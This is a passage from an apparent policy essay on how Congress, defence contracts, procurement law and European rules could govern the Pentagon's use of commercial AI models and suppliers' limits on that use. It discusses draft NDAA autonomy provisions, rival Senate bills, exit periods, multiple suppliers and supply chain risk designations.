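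A statute would not automatically give that resident a remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People challenging secret uses of AI would face the same problem. But congressional committees and inspectors general can examine classified programmes, and a statute gives them a standard to apply. They have much less reason to enforce a promise the Pentagon made to a company.

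Congress is also slow, and models improve every few months. That is a reason to write rules about what the government may do to people, because they go out of date more slowly than rules about particular technology. Congress might authorise a use that a supplier finds abhorrent. The supplier's right to decline would still matter, but the supplier could no longer complain that nobody had decided the question democratically.

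### What Congress had done by early December

Congress would most likely legislate on this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft 18 to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the AI provisions, which mostly follow a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions into the draft.

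The draft encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons but would set conditions. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive uses without clearly defining it. The draft fills in some of the meaning:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- The weapon must keep records of the targets it selected and why.
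- The Pentagon's testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a record of failures and near misses.
- No AI system may take the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Putting these conditions in a statute would matter even where they repeat the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself. A statute would make OpenAI's weapons clause firmer, since that clause only follows existing requirements, and would narrow every other "any lawful use" clause already signed, including xAI's. Enforcement is a weakness, because the administration's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds while Congress was giving the office more to test.

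Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using this technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Read literally, that would stop the office that wanted to find everyone who visits both a naval base and a consulate. It would also protect foreign students, whom OpenAI's ban does not cover, but perhaps not an American living in Berlin. The Arms Control Association considers the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. A broad ban with little detail lets government lawyers argue that analysing purchased data is not "tracking".

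The rival bills differ most in what they count as a weapon. Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, covers systems that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. S. 4697, also before Congress, covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. If a system identifies 40 buildings as possible targets and an officer chooses one, Kelly's definition excludes the system because a human made the selection, but S. 4697 might well cover it.

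Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, addresses that case more directly. It covers semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, and would give the Pentagon 90 days to write rules establishing a clear chain of command for each. Such rules would address a concern Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, described to Small Wars Journal (2026), that an autonomous system might kill civilians with no identifiable human decision-maker.

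| Measure | Main effect | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate NDAA (S. 4784) | Human control of weapons, nuclear launch ban, limits on domestic surveillance | Democrats blocked it in July, and leaders are negotiating a final text |
| House NDAA | Orders the Pentagon to update its AI and autonomous weapons policy | The House passed it in July |
| Coons–Reed bill | Basis for the Senate's AI provisions | Largely absorbed into the Senate draft |
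| Kelly's bill (S. 4682) | "Ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Partly absorbed into the Senate draft |
| Schiff's HALO Act | Accountable individuals for each system | Introduced in June |
| Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Bans AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced in June, and the Senate draft omits the ban |
| Don Beyer's House bill | Human command responsibility for AI-enabled weapons | Drafted in July |
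| Bipartisan Senate bill on AI contractors | New reporting requirements and voluntary guidance | Announced in October |

The last of these would reach suppliers most directly. Vincent (2026) says in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the requirements would apply to large AI contractors. Better reporting would help Congress notice a problem, but voluntary guidance would not settle whether a supplier may refuse to allow a particular use.

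The argument over AI did not delay the defence bill. The House passed it 216 to 212, and Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats then won the November elections and take control of Congress in January. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began moving a shell bill that could carry the NDAA together with temporary funding to avert a shutdown on 11 December. He thought the text might be ready that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). It was not yet clear which AI provisions would survive.

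Anything not passed by 3 January lapses with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to start again. Their prospects would be better then, since Reed, a sponsor of the Senate's AI provisions, is the senior Democrat on the committee. President Trump could still veto a stricter version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Remedies inside the contract

Agencies and suppliers could make several improvements without waiting for Congress, although NSPM-11 would now get in the way of some of them.

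An agency could describe its intended uses in the request for quotations and require each bidder to list every use it forbids. Officials would compare those limits alongside price and quality, and the winner could not add to them later. The agency could also ask for two prices, one with the restrictions and one without, to learn what unrestricted use costs. The agreed terms would bind only the agency and the winning bidder. Under current policy, most suppliers with limits would lose, but a lost bid is a far smaller harm than a supply chain risk designation. The process would be harder to use for classified work, because the agency can describe those uses only to bidders with clearances.

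A guaranteed exit period would address the fear that a supplier might suddenly withdraw. The supplier would promise to keep the service running for a fixed time after either side ended the contract, and the government would promise to pay and to respect the agreed limits until then. Judging by the move away from Claude, 90 days would be too short for a widely used system, and 180 would be about right. The supplier might spend those six months serving a use it believes the contract forbids, so the contract could name an arbitrator with a security clearance who could suspend the disputed use within days and leave everything else running.

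Continuity is easier to promise when the model runs on the government's own systems, as Claude did, because the supplier cannot turn it off. The government then needs security fixes and a licence that lasts through the exit period.

Using several suppliers for each task binds only the buyer. If each of three suppliers had a one-in-five chance of refusing some use, and they decided independently, all three would refuse less than 1% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because the companies hire from the same pool of engineers and react to the same scandals. The Pentagon would also have to test every model and rewrite its tools to work with each one. Still, using several suppliers would do the most to make a supplier's refusal tolerable to both sides. It would not help people who want the refusal to stop the use, because the work would go to another supplier.

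### A separate subsidiary for government work

A company could also put its government business in a subsidiary with its own board. The parent would license its model to the subsidiary, whose directors would hold security clearances and decide which uses to accept. Foreign-owned defence contractors already operate similarly under proxy agreements.

It fits a mission-constrained company less well. Delaware courts normally expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to run it for the parent's benefit, so if the parent has a mission, the subsidiary's board has good reason to follow that mission too. The company would then face the same dispute with an extra layer of directors. If the parent instead gave up control by contract, the subsidiary could sign any terms it liked, and critics would reasonably say the parent had got around its own charter.

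The subsidiary would also depend on the parent for every new model. Ben & Jerry's board had formal authority over the brand while Unilever ran the business, and the board lost. A subsidiary's board might be in much the same position if it could accept a military use but could not make the parent's engineers train a model for that use. The arrangement works better for the narrower problem of keeping classified information from trustees, founders and foreign investors who don't need to see it.

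### Narrower powers to exclude

Congress could amend section 4713 so that a supplier counts as a supply chain risk only if it acts covertly or with hostile intent. That would restore Judge Henderson's reading and bind every agency. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it disliked.

CCIA argues that without such a limit, the law becomes a "potentially coercive mechanism" in contract negotiations. But with the limit, a hostile supplier could disclose a remote shut-off in the small print and then claim that it had hidden nothing. Congress could address this by letting agencies exclude a product for any function that makes it unsafe for a particular system, even if the supplier disclosed it. It could still require proof of bad intent before agencies bar the supplier from other companies' subcontracts.

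Better procedure would also help. TechNet points out that section 4713 already provides for 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, which the Pentagon skipped by claiming urgency. Congress could require officials to explain the urgency in writing and hold the hearing soon afterwards. But a narrower section 4713 would not undo NSPM-11. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court. Ending a supplier's own contracts under a published policy is at least more proportionate than calling the supplier a danger to the country.

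### The same refusal in Europe

Constantin argues that this dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence, so a company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. Constantin is right about AI regulation but leaves out purchasing law, which gives the supplier somewhat more recourse.

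The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a ministry ask bidders to disclose restrictions on a product's use that arise from export controls or security arrangements, and to commit to supplying it in a crisis. The list of possible requests is open-ended, so a ministry could also ask about limits that the supplier chose for itself. A company that would not accept the ministry's terms would normally just lose the contract. If it signed and then refused a use that the contract allowed, the ministry could treat the breach as grave professional misconduct and exclude the company from later purchases.

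The directive also allows a ministry to exclude a bidder, even on secret evidence, if the bidder is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security. Its preamble mentions risks from a product's features or the bidder's shareholding structure, so a ministry could conceivably cite a model's built-in refusals or a trust like Anthropic's. This power is about as broad as the one in the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, but each exclusion applies to only one purchase, and the bidder can ask a national court or review body to overturn it. Governments can avoid the directive for some arms purchases by invoking their essential security interests.

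Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also covers defence purchases. It lets an authority exclude a supplier it considers a threat to national security, without proof of sabotage or deceit, but the authority must first give the supplier a reasonable opportunity to respond. Ministers can also put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation, and the supplier can appeal to the courts. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a chance to respond before the decision.

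A European ministry that buys an American model also risks having the US government interrupt the service. Constantin reports that in June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and that Indian developers lost access overnight. A company's promise of continuity would offer little protection against such an order, so European governments have a reason to buy from a European developer such as France's Mistral, whatever its usage policy says.
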